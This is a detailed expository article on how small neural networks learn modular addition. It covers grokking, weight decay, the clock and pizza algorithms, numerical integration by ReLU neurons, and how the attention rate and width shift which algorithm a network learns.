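# Which algorithm a neural network groks when several would solve the task

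## Modular addition, grokking and what it means for two networks to differ

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number p, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. The answer, written (a + b) mod p, is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 7, for example, the sum of 5 and 4 is 2. Researchers have used this small problem since 2022 to study how neural networks learn. A network can learn it completely, and researchers can, with patience, work out from the trained weights how the network computes its answers. They have found that networks with perfect scores do not all compute the sum in the same way. It is harder to establish what in training determines the method a particular network learns.

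### The table and the network

The problem fits in a table with p rows and p columns, one cell for each ordered pair (a, b). Experimenters train the network on some of the cells and check whether it fills in the rest correctly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compare this to solving a Sudoku puzzle. The inputs are bare symbols, with no digits and no hint that 5 comes after 4. If someone renamed the numbers consistently, the network would face the same problem. The network has to learn any notion of order or wrapping around from the training cells.

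In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used p = 113, which gives 12,769 cells, and trained on 30% of them. Their network was a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, with only one layer. It turns each input number into an embedding, a learned vector of 128 entries. An attention step combines the vectors of the two inputs, and a layer of 512 neurons transforms the result. The network then outputs 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest logit is its prediction. Random guessing would be right once in 113 tries. Other experimenters use different values of p, or leave out attention and train a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of layers of neurons, so numbers from different studies are often not directly comparable.

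### Grokking and weight decay

Power and colleagues trained small transformers on tables for about a dozen operations and found that the networks could be extremely late to succeed on the held-out cells. In their best-known run, on division mod 97 with half the table for training, accuracy on the training cells was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out cells took close to a million steps to reach that level and barely improved before step 100,000. They called this late generalization grokking. The gap was shorter in the addition experiments of Nanda and colleagues, where the network had memorized its training cells by about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and generalized at around epoch 10,000. The gap also depended on the amount of data. With 60% of the table or more, the network generalized at once, and with 20% or less, it still hadn't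 after 40,000 epochs. *Omnigrok* (2022) also reports grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, though in a weaker form and under a slightly non-standard set-up.

The usual explanation for the late change involves weight decay, a steady pull of all weights toward zero during training. Early on, the pressure to get the training cells right is much stronger than this pull, and the network memorizes them because that is the quickest way to fit them. Once the training cells are right, that pressure nearly vanishes. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), summarizing theoretical work by Boursier and colleagues, describes weight decay as the main source of change from then on. Many settings of the weights fit the training cells equally well, and weight decay moves the network toward those with smaller weights. Memorizing more cells takes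 more total weight, whereas a rule that covers the whole table takes the same amount however many cells the training set contains, so with enough data the rule needs less weight than memorization.

Nanda and colleagues only speculate about the relative size of the weights each solution needs, but their measurements fit that speculation. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the sum of squared weights fell slowly while a general mechanism for addition gradually formed, with no visible effect on held-out accuracy. The sum then dropped sharply as the memorized part disappeared, and held-out accuracy jumped only then.

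Weight decay does not seem to be strictly necessary for grokking. When Nanda and colleagues switched it off, their network did not grok, but the network of Power and colleagues grokked without it in a run of a million steps, far longer than the 40,000 steps of Nanda and colleagues' standard run. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, could also replace weight decay. So some pressure toward simpler solutions seems to help a great deal, and weight decay is the most convenient way to apply it.

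The amount of weight decay matters too. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) describes 7,560 training runs on addition mod 23, across 84 learning rates (the size of each training step) and 90 strengths of weight decay. Depending on these two settings, a network memorized, grokked, learned the training cells and later lost them, or never fitted them. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that weight decay was the dominant factor and that its useful range was narrow. Chance also affects whether a network groks at all. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of networks with about 12,000 parameters, individual runs flipped between grokking and not grokking depending on the seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) and the numerical environment.

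### Numbers on a circle

The general mechanism usually starts from a geometric arrangement. The embedding places the numbers 0 to p − 1 at equal spacing around a circle, with the number t at the point

(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p)).

The integer k is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers wind around the circle as t runs from 0 to p − 1. With k = 1, they sit in their ordinary order, like the hours on a clock. With k = 2, each number sits two places past the previous one, so the sequence goes around twice and the second lap fills the gaps left by the first.

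The circle is useful because angles wrap around at a full turn just as sums wrap around at p. Add the angle of a to the angle of b and the result is the angle of (a + b) mod p, whatever the frequency. For p = 7 and the sum 5 + 4:

| Frequency k | Order around the circle | Angle of 5 | Angle of 4 | Total, less whole turns | Number at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5/7 turn | 4/7 turn | 2/7 turn | 2 |
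| 2 | 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 | 3/7 turn | 1/7 turn | 4/7 turn | 2 |
| 3 | 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2 | 1/7 turn | 5/7 turn | 6/7 turn | 2 |

Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 give mirror images of these three circles. In general, a prime p larger than 2 has (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies, so p = 113 has 56.

One circle would be enough for perfect arithmetic, but networks typically use several because this widens the gap between the correct answer's score and the others. In the simplest case, a circle of frequency k gives the candidate answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The correct c gets the maximum score of 1, but its neighbours on the circle score almost as much. Nanda and colleagues work this out for p = 113 and k = 14, where an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. A second circle with k = 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.990, so its total is close to zero, against 2 for the correct one.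 An answer that is wrong by 16 still scores 0.994 and 0.961 on these two circles, but a third circle with k = 52 gives it a score well below zero. Waves of different frequencies all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. A network could also widen the gap by scaling up all its scores, but that takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises.

The finished network keeps only a few frequencies. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, it relied on five of the 56. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes grokking as a three-stage process in which weight decay prunes the frequencies that are not part of the solution.

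Networks that learn modular addition often arrange the numbers in a circle, but not always. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many one-layer transformers on addition mod 59. Of those with perfect held-out accuracy, only 34% passed a strict test of circularity. Some of the others had arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. Most of what researchers know about the algorithms for modular addition concerns the circular networks.

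### Four levels of difference

Suppose two networks both fill in the whole table correctly. Whether they have learned "the same thing" depends on how closely we compare them, and it helps to distinguish four levels of detail.

Two networks differ in their answers if they predict different numbers for at least one cell of the addition table. A network that has only memorized differs in this way from one that has grokked, but two perfect networks don't differ from each other.

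The algorithm is the sequence of mathematical steps from inputs to answer. Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with attention held constant. Both reached perfect accuracy and placed the numbers on circles. The network with ordinary attention used the clock algorithm, which adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates. The network with constant attention used the pizza algorithm, which averages the two input vectors and reads the answer from the direction of the midpoint. Networks may not divide cleanly into these two types, since Zhong and colleagues suspect that some use the clock algorithm on some of their circles and the pizza algorithm on the rest.

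Networks that use the same algorithm can still run it at different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues repeated their main experiment with four other seeds and found the same trigonometric procedure every time. The main run used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52; another used 2, 9, 19 and 31; a third used 40, 44 and 53. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found the same pattern in a wider family of tasks, including composing rearrangements of five objects. Their networks consistently used one family of algorithm, but the seed and training settings affected which components they used within it (the counterpart of frequencies), how many they used and the order in which these appeared. They call this weak universality, meaning that networks share general principles but differ arbitrarily in the details.

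For modular addition, it is reasonable to treat a change of frequency as a small difference. When p is prime, multiplying every number in the addition table by the same nonzero constant gives an addition table with the symbols renamed. This renaming turns a circle of one frequency into a circle of another. Since the symbols have no meaning for the network at the start, no single frequency is inherently easier than the rest. However, some sets of frequencies separate the right answer from the wrong ones better than others do.

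The circuit is the particular set of neurons and weights that carries out the algorithm in one network. (Chughtai and colleagues describe a separate circuit for each component, which mixes this level with the previous one.) *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a difference at this level, using perceptrons trained on addition mod 31. Under a standard learning rule, the computation used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. Equalizing the strength of the learning signal across neurons raised this to about 254, while the periodic computation stayed the same. Average accuracy on held-out cells fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, so the answers were not quite identical, but the difference is too small to suggest a new algorithm.

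A report that some change in training "led to a different solution" therefore means little unless we know at what level the solutions differ. Different frequencies or numbers of active neurons are not evidence of a different algorithm. It is just as easy to mistake different algorithms for the same one, because two networks with similar-looking circles may combine them by different rules.

### The limit that the finite table sets

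Networks with all of these internal differences can still behave identically. For p = 113 there are only 12,769 possible inputs, and the training and held-out cells together cover all of them. A clock network and a pizza network that are both correct on every cell therefore give the same prediction for every possible input.

The networks' outputs can differ in confidence, meaning how far the correct logit is above the others. In the pizza network of Zhong and colleagues, the correct logit depended strongly on the difference a − b, while in the clock network it did not. This measurable difference helps researchers tell the algorithms apart, but it never changes the answer of a perfectly accurate network. Extending conclusions from these networks to systems that meet new inputs, where different internals could produce different behavior, requires separate support.

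### Path dependence

Path dependence is how much the final model depends on the details and order of its training, given the same final task. If it is high, a small early difference can change the final model, perhaps because whatever the network learns first removes the pressure to learn an alternative. If it is low, different training paths lead to the same final model, and inspecting the network halfway through may reveal little about that model because later training can erase what the network had learned.

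In grokking, a network first memorizes the training data, and further training replaces memorization with a solution that generalizes. This suggests low path dependence, but only in the move from memorization to a correct solution. Among solutions that are correct on every input, the pressure to change may be much weaker, and a network could plausibly keep whichever it reached first. Path dependence can also differ between the algorithm and its details. The seed clearly affects which frequencies the network uses, but it could do so without changing the algorithm.

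Experimenters have varied four things that might decide the solution: the architecture, the random seed, an added preference such as a penalty or a different learning rule, and earlier training on another task or under other settings. A new architecture changes which solutions are easy to build, and a penalty that stays on until the end changes what counts as a good solution, so either could have an effect even without path dependence, that is, even if the final solution did not depend on the network's history. The sharper test is to take two networks with the same architecture, start them differently or train one differently for a while early on, then give both the same final training and see whether they still differ at the end.

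## Reverse-engineered networks: the clock and pizza algorithms step by step

The clock and pizza algorithms both start by placing the inputs a and b on a circle, and they finish with almost the same formula for the logits. They differ in the step between, where the network combines the two points into something that depends on a + b. Let w = 2πk/p. On a circle of frequency k, a is at (cos wa, sin wa) and b is at (cos wb, sin wb).

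### The clock

The clock algorithm computes the point at angle w(a + b). The addition formulas of trigonometry give its two coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

To score a candidate answer c, the network multiplies these coordinates by cos wc and sin wc and adds the results. The same formulas turn that total into a single wave:

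cos(w(a + b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) · sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's logit for one frequency, the score that the network adds up over all its circles, as described earlier.

Scoring is easy for a neural network, because cos wc and sin wc are fixed numbers for each c and can be stored as output weights. Computing the point at angle w(a + b) is harder, because it requires products such as cos wa · cos wb. A layer of weights can only scale its inputs and add them, so from the two embeddings it can make a function of a plus a function of b, but not a product of the two. Some nonlinear part of the network has to do the multiplying.

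Attention is a natural place to compute the products that the clock algorithm needs. An attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in the attention step) gives each input a weight and uses those weights to average vectors read from the inputs. If the weight on a varies as a wave in a and b, and the vectors do too, then weight times vector contains these products.

Nanda and colleagues found this arrangement in their main network. In each of its four heads, the weight on a was close to

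0.5 + α(cos wa − cos wb) + β(sin wa − sin wb)

with constants α and β particular to the head. This expression explained between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance in the weights. Two heads, working at frequencies 35 and 52, also read out vectors at their own frequency, and so produced products of waves. The remaining pair worked at frequency 42 with opposite waves, which cancelled when the network added their outputs. All that pair did was make the embeddings larger. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay had kept the embeddings small and that the network used two heads to compensate.

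No attention head multiplies the terms at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, so the layer of neurons presumably does. Nanda and colleagues attribute the multiplication to attention and neurons together, but they do not work out how the neurons multiply.

The products do appear in the neurons' output. The weights from neurons to logits lay almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the neurons' activity was 44.6 cos wa · cos wb − 43.6 sin wa · sin wb. The two coefficients are nearly equal in size, as the addition formula requires. Across the ten directions, a single wave in a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variance. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these directions, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by half. When they removed only these directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which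 is worse than giving every answer the same score.

### The pizza

The pizza algorithm averages the two embeddings. This is a purely linear step, and a network whose attention is constant does something close to it automatically. The midpoint of the two points on the circle is

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The right-hand side separates the sum from the difference. The sum sets the angle, w(a + b)/2, of the line through the centre on which the midpoint lies, and the difference sets the midpoint's distance from the centre, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line, and the lines for different answers divide the disc into slices. Zhong and colleagues named the algorithm after these slices because the network has to determine which slice the midpoint is in.

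The midpoint's angle is only half of w(a + b), and the midpoint can fall on either side of the centre. With p = 7 and k = 1, the numbers sit in their ordinary order around the circle, and the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3. The numbers 1 and 5 also add up to 6, but they are closer together the other way round, through 6 and 0, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 6.5, exactly opposite 3. Doubling the angle gives w(a + b) for both pairs, because twice 3 is 6, and twice 6.5 is 13, which is also 6 on a circle of seven.

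How can a network double an angle without multiplying? Write t for the midpoint's angle. The doubled angle has the coordinates cos 2t and sin 2t, and the algorithm relies on the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The approximation of cos 2t by |cos t| − |sin t| works because cos 2t equals cos² t − sin² t, which factors into (|cos t| − |sin t|) · (|cos t| + |sin t|). The second factor always lies between 1 and about 1.41, so dropping it can shrink the result toward zero but never changes its sign. The approximation is exact at multiples of 45 degrees. At 22.5 degrees it gives 0.54, while the true value is 0.71. The error never exceeds 0.17.

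If the midpoint has coordinates (x, y), the network can therefore compute

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b))

The same trick with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the other coordinate:

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · sin(w(a + b))

The absolute values remove the sign of the midpoint, so it no longer matters on which side of the centre it fell. From here the network scores the candidates as the clock does, by multiplying with the constants cos wc and sin wc and adding. The pizza's logit is

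|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

These networks can compute an absolute value with two neurons. Their neurons use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The networks never multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b.

The extra factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is the length of the midpoint vector, and a network that starts by adding the embeddings can't easily avoid it. Zhong and colleagues prove that any linear combination of the four coordinates that treats a and b alike must equal cos(w(a − b)/2) times a function of a + b. They therefore identify the pizza algorithm by this factor in the logits rather than by a particular circuit.

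### Three pairs with the same sum

An example with p = 7 and k = 1 shows the effect of the factor. The pairs (3, 3), (2, 4) and (1, 5) all sum to 6, and the strongest wrong answers are 5 and 0, the neighbours of 6 on the circle. The margin is the correct logit minus the logit of either neighbour.

| Pair | Steps apart on the circle | Clock: correct logit | Clock: margin | Pizza: correct logit | Pizza: margin |
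|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.38 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| (1, 5) | 3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Both algorithms get all three sums right. But the pizza's margin on (1, 5) is less than a quarter of its margin on (3, 3), so a small error elsewhere in the network could change the prediction to 5 or 0. The margin is smaller because 1 and 5 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

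When p is even, some pairs of numbers lie exactly opposite each other on the circle, and the pizza algorithm fails on those pairs if it uses only one circle. On a clock face, for example, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both the centre, so averaging can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. When p is odd, no pair is exactly opposite, but the pairs nearest to opposite get closer to it as p grows. For p = 59, the factor drops to about 0.027 for these pairs.

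Other frequencies can help here because they reorder the numbers. With k = 2, 1 and 5 are neighbours on the circle and their factor is 0.90. If the network adds up the pizza logits from all three frequencies with equal strength, the margin on (1, 5) rises from 0.08 to 1.52, and the pizza no longer nearly fails on any pair. Its margins are still uneven, with 1.52 on (2, 4) and 3.5 on (3, 3), while a clock with the same three frequencies has a margin of 3.5 on every pair.

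A pizza network therefore uses extra frequencies both to make up for its weak pairs and to lower the scores of wrong answers.

### Evidence from Models A and B

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers. Model A is the pizza network, with constant attention, and Model B is the clock network, with ordinary attention. (A sentence at the start of the paper's fourth section mistakenly swaps the two names.) Both have 512 neurons and were trained on 80% of the 3,481 cells of the table for p = 59.

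One test is to shift the embedding of a or b slightly and measure how a logit changes. A pizza network's logits depend only on the sum of the two embeddings, so a small shift has the same effect on either. In a clock network, the logit of c rises fastest when a moves in the direction of c − b, or when b moves in the direction of c − a, and these directions differ unless a = b. Zhong and colleagues measured the average similarity of the two responses, which they call gradient symmetricity. It was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

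This is strong evidence that Model B doesn't use the pizza algorithm, but it doesn't show that Model B uses only the clock algorithm. By the clock formula, the similarity for a pair is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs, so a perfect clock would score about 0%. Model B's score of 33% means that some of its computation may treat the two inputs symmetrically.

Zhong and colleagues also tested the formulas on individual circles. They computed the embedding's principal components, the directions in which the embedding vectors vary most. In these two models the components come in pairs, and each pair contains one circle. They kept only one pair in the embedding, ran the rest of the network unchanged, and compared the logits for every combination of a, b and c with the clock and pizza formulas. For each of Model A's three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of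 the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%.

The 75% is a poor fit for the clock, because both formulas contain the wave cos(w(a + b − c)), which guarantees a good deal of agreement. Even logits that followed the pizza formula exactly would match the clock formula at about 80% when scored the same way.

Model A's accuracy after isolation also matched the pizza formula's prediction. With one circle, Model A got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. Model B was 100% accurate with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b. However, Model B's correct logits varied with a + b after isolation, which fits neither formula; the clock formula makes them constant. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the final scoring step becomes imprecise when only one circle remains.

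The algorithm can also be read directly from the weights of another network, which has no attention and passes the sum of the two embeddings through two layers of neurons. Accuracy stayed at 100% without the second layer's ReLU, so the network didn't need it. Each circle had its own neurons in the first layer, with hardly any overlap. For one output direction, the network combined 44 neurons, and their weighted total closely followed the wave 8 cos(2t + 2), where t is again the midpoint's angle. This is the cosine of the doubled angle, apart from a change of scale and a constant shift in the angle. The network uses the algorithm derived above, but its circuit is much larger than a handful of absolute values.

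In one run with ordinary attention, Zhong and colleagues saw a pizza-like pattern in the logits early in training that gradually disappeared. This bears on path dependence because, at least in that run, the network did not keep the pizza-like computation it formed first.

### How a layer of neurons doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues calculated the 44 neurons' total and confirmed that they double the angle. They did not explain why so many neurons with seemingly irregular weights produce such a clean wave. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. They trained 151 constant-attention transformers, each with 512 neurons and a different seed, on addition mod 59, and studied one in detail.

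Almost every neuron in that network worked on a single frequency. For most neurons, one frequency explained more than 96% of the variance in the input and more than 98% of the variance in the output weights. Neurons with the same frequency differed in their phase φ, an angle that sets which midpoint directions activate the neuron most. For a midpoint vector of a given length at angle t, the neuron's activity was proportional to ReLU(cos(t + φ)). The neuron changed the logit of c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ).

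The 2 in that last expression is the important part. Each neuron's output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase, and the phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle. With enough neurons, the total over all of them approaches an integral over φ, which Yip and colleagues solve exactly:

∫ ReLU(cos(t + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

The doubling comes from the ReLU, which cuts off the negative half of a cosine wave. The remaining wave is the sum of a constant, a wave at the original frequency, a weaker wave at double the frequency and some small waves at higher frequencies. The output phases line up the double-frequency parts of all the neurons, so these add while the other parts cancel. If the midpoint falls on the far side of the centre, its angle changes by half a turn. Doubling makes that a full turn, so the result is the same.

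Yip and colleagues describe this as numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of narrow rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The size of the neuron's weights determines the rectangle's width, and the curve's value at the neuron's phase determines its height.

The absolute-value recipe is a very coarse version of the same approximation to the integral. Computing |x| − |y| takes four ReLU neurons with phases a quarter turn apart. Their output weights are +1, −1, +1 and −1, the values of cos 2φ at those phases. A trained network has many more neurons for each frequency, so its rectangles are narrower. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied closely, the error was between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. A network with four neurons per coordinate and one with a hundred would have different circuits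 but use the same algorithm.

Yip and colleagues also used the integral to prove an upper bound on the neuron layer's error from its weights alone, without trying every pair of inputs. For the four frequencies, the bounds were 48% to 70% of the integral's size. The true error is far smaller, and they say they don't fully understand how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel. Still, a bound below 100% is informative, and there would be no short way to prove one without an account of what the neurons jointly compute.

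Across the other seeds, numerical integration seems to describe the typical pizza network well, though a sizeable minority fit it less neatly. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons did not match. In 78 of those 100 networks, the phase approximately doubled at every frequency, but only 54 of the 100 met Yip and colleagues' standard for evenly spread phases.

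### Doubled circles and the weak pairs

One way to handle near-opposite pairs is to use several unrelated frequencies. Another, found in trained networks, is to add a second circle at exactly twice the frequency of the first.

On the doubled circle, the midpoint of a and b already lies along the angle w(a + b), so the network doesn't need to double anything. The drawback is that the midpoint comes with the factor cos(w(a − b)), which can be positive or negative. The network gives this circle a negative weight in the scoring, so that its contribution is proportional to

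−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

If a and b are nearly opposite on the original circle, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1 and the doubled circle adds almost its maximum to the correct answer's logit. If a and b are close together, the doubled circle subtracts from that logit, but the original circle contributes enough to make up for the loss. In the example with p = 7, adding the doubled circle's contribution with a weight of 0.4 changes the correct logit from 1 to 0.60 for (3, 3), from 0.62 to 0.71 for (2, 4), and from 0.22 to 0.58 for (1, 5).

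Zhong and colleagues call these doubled circles accompanying pizzas. Each of Model A's three main circles had one, and the formula above explained 97% to 98% of the variance in the logits for each accompanying circle in isolation. They mattered little to the finished network, which still had 99.7% accuracy with all three removed and the rest of the embedding intact. (The 91.4% reported earlier comes from keeping only the three main circles.) But in a similar network after 600 epochs, removing just one accompanying circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles form early to handle the weak pairs and that weight decay later prunes them.

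The doubled circles had a larger effect in the networks of Yip and colleagues. When they fitted formulas to the complete logits of their closely studied pizza network, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula only 86%. To find out why, they split the ReLU into two halves using the identity ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. For the absolute-value half, the figures were 85% for the clock formula and 99% for the pizza formula, so the pizza algorithm was clearly present. A smaller signal at double each neuron's main frequency, much of it passing through the linear half, evened out the logits. In the other seeds, the second-strongest frequency was likewise twice the strongest in about 84% of neurons.

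So a network can compute its answers by the pizza algorithm and still have logits that look like a clock network's. Nanda and colleagues had reported that the clock formula explained 95% of the variance in their network's logits, but it can explain just as much in a repaired pizza network. The multiplication in their network's attention heads, which they traced for two of its five frequencies, is stronger evidence that it uses the clock algorithm. The asymmetric gradients of Model B, a similar transformer, also support this.

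Differences in training may explain why the logits were visibly uneven in Model A but not in Yip and colleagues' network. Zhong and colleagues set weight decay to 2 and trained for 20,000 epochs, while Yip and colleagues set it to 0.01 and trained for 10,000. If weight decay prunes the doubled circles, more of them should survive with the weaker decay. This is a guess from comparing the two set-ups, and neither group reports testing it.

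*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of one underlying computation.

### Networks without clear circles

Everything so far applies to networks whose embeddings form clean circles, which were a minority in the experiments of Zhong and colleagues. Their test scores how close each of the embedding's first four principal components is to a pure wave. A network counts as circular if the average score is at least 99.5%. About a third of one-layer networks passed, compared with about 10%, 12% and 6% of networks with two, three and four layers.

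Zhong and colleagues leave analysing the other networks, which show lines and looping curves, to future work. It is therefore unclear how many of these networks use a third algorithm and how many use a version of the clock or pizza algorithm that the test misses.

*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that embedding vectors tended to form either circles or grids, with the numbers in regular steps. Networks with circles had higher held-out accuracy on average, and irregularities in a grid were associated with lower accuracy. This suggests that some non-circular embeddings are unfinished or damaged solutions. It can't explain the non-circular networks that Zhong and colleagues plotted, because these were fully accurate on held-out cells.

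*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes that the odd shapes come from the way researchers plot the embedding. A network with several frequencies has several circles, each spread over two components. If a plot pairs a component from one circle with a component from another, the points trace a looping Lissajous curve even though both circles are intact.

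This explains the shape of the curves better than it explains the failed test. The test scores each component separately, so a pure wave passes whichever component it is plotted against. But when two circles are about equally large, principal component analysis has no unique way to separate them and may return components that mix their frequencies. Those components would fail the test even though the network is periodic. Fitting waves of known frequency directly to the embedding would avoid this problem and show how many of the supposedly non-circular networks are ordinary ones with overlapping circles.

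## Architecture sweeps: how attention and width change the learned algorithm

Model A, with constant attention, and Model B, with ordinary attention, are single networks at opposite ends of a scale. Comparing them can't show at what amount of attention the learned algorithm changes from the pizza to the clock, or whether anything besides attention matters. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained many more transformers with intermediate amounts of attention, and also varied their width and depth.

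### Turning attention down

Each attention head has a matrix M of weights with which it combines the inputs. Zhong and colleagues replaced M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate. At α = 1, the head works normally. At α = 0, every input gets a weight of 1 and the head simply adds the two vectors, which is the pizza's averaging step apart from a factor of two.

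With only two inputs, a little algebra shows what happens in between. Let v_a and v_b be the vectors that the head reads from the inputs, and let m be the weight that ordinary attention would give to a, so that b would get 1 − m. The head's output is then

(1 − α/2)(v_a + v_b) + α(m − ½)(v_a − v_b)

The first term is a plain sum, which is all the pizza needs. Because m depends on both inputs, the second term contains products of a function of a and a function of b, which the clock needs. Lowering α strengthens the first term and weakens the second. Relative to the first term, the second is a third as strong at α = 0.5 as under ordinary attention, and a ninth as strong at α = 0.2. It disappears only at α = 0. At any other rate the head can still multiply, but the network needs larger weights to restore the products to full strength, and weight decay penalises them.

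Zhong and colleagues ran three sets of experiments, all on addition mod 59, and in each they drew α at random between 0 and 1. The first used one-layer transformers of width 128. In the second, they also drew the width at random, between 32 and 512 on a logarithmic scale. The third used width 128 and two, three or four layers. They trained every model from scratch. Most reached 100% held-out accuracy within 20,000 epochs, and they discarded the rest.

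Here, a transformer of width d has embeddings with d entries, four attention heads of about d/4 dimensions each, and 4d neurons. Increasing the width from 32 to 512 therefore raises the number of neurons from 128 to 2,048, while the number of heads stays at four.

### Two scores for labelling a network

Nobody can reverse-engineer hundreds of networks by hand, so Zhong and colleagues turned two differences between Models A and B into scores.

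The first is gradient symmetricity, the similarity of a logit's responses to small shifts in the two embeddings, which the comparison of Models A and B has already used. Let Q(a, b, c) be the logit of the candidate c for the inputs a and b. The score is

s = average over (a, b, c) of sim(∂Q/∂E_a, ∂Q/∂E_b)

where E_a and E_b are the embeddings of the inputs, and sim is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Zhong and colleagues averaged over a random sample of 100 triples.

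The second score is distance irrelevance. Let L(a, b) be the correct logit for the pair (a, b). The score is

q = (average over d of the standard deviation of L among pairs with a − b = d) / (standard deviation of L over all pairs)

If the correct logit depends only on the difference a − b, as in the pizza formula, it does not vary among pairs with the same difference, and q is 0. If the difference does not affect the logit, q is close to 1. The difference accounts for at most 1 − q² of the variance in the correct logits, which is at most 97% for Model A and 28% for Model B.

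| | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza formula | 1 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.994 | 0.17 |
| Cut-off for the pizza side | above 0.98 | below 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.334 | 0.85 |
| Clock formula | about 0 | undefined |

The last entry is undefined because the clock formula gives every pair the same correct logit, so q becomes zero divided by zero. In a real clock network, q is computed from whatever variation remains in the correct logits. A high q therefore means only that this variation doesn't follow a − b, and is not direct evidence that the network multiplies. The score also doesn't depend on how large the variation is, so a network with almost constant correct logits gets a low q if the little variation it has follows a − b.

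The cut-off for distance irrelevance is also somewhat arbitrary. Zhong and colleagues separate pizzas from clocks at 0.6, but they describe typical pizza values as below 0.5 in the preprint and below 0.4 in the published version. A network at 0.5 therefore counts as a pizza under the 0.6 cut-off but falls outside both typical ranges.

When the scores conflict, the published version relies on distance irrelevance to identify a pizza and on gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock. This is sensible, but gradient symmetricity is less reliable at low α. At α = 0, attention is constant, and the two embeddings reach the neurons as a sum, except for a skip connection that carries the second embedding around the attention step. Without that connection, the two gradients would be identical whatever the neurons did with the sum. A score near 1 at α = 0 therefore mostly reflects the architecture and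 is weak evidence of which computation the network learned. Distance irrelevance is more informative in this case.

### The phase diagram

At width 128, networks with a low attention rate mostly scored as pizzas and those with a high rate as clocks. Zhong and colleagues also varied the width and plotted a phase diagram, which shows which algorithm appears at each combination of settings. The boundary was almost a straight line, and it moved to higher attention rates as the networks got wider. A wide network can therefore score as a pizza at an attention rate where a narrow one would score as a clock.

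I put little weight on how straight the line is because Zhong and colleagues fitted it by logistic regression, which in its usual form draws a straight boundary whatever the data look like.

The paper describes the transition as sharp in its introduction but as continuous when discussing the networks near the boundary. Sorting every run into one of two categories produces a boundary whether the transition is sharp or continuous.

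Some networks near the boundary may be hybrids that use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Zhong and colleagues infer that hybrids exist from the gradual change in scores, but do not reverse-engineer one. The main network of Nanda and colleagues might be a hybrid, since its attention heads multiplied at only two of its five frequencies. An intermediate score could also come from a network that uses something between the two algorithms on every circle.

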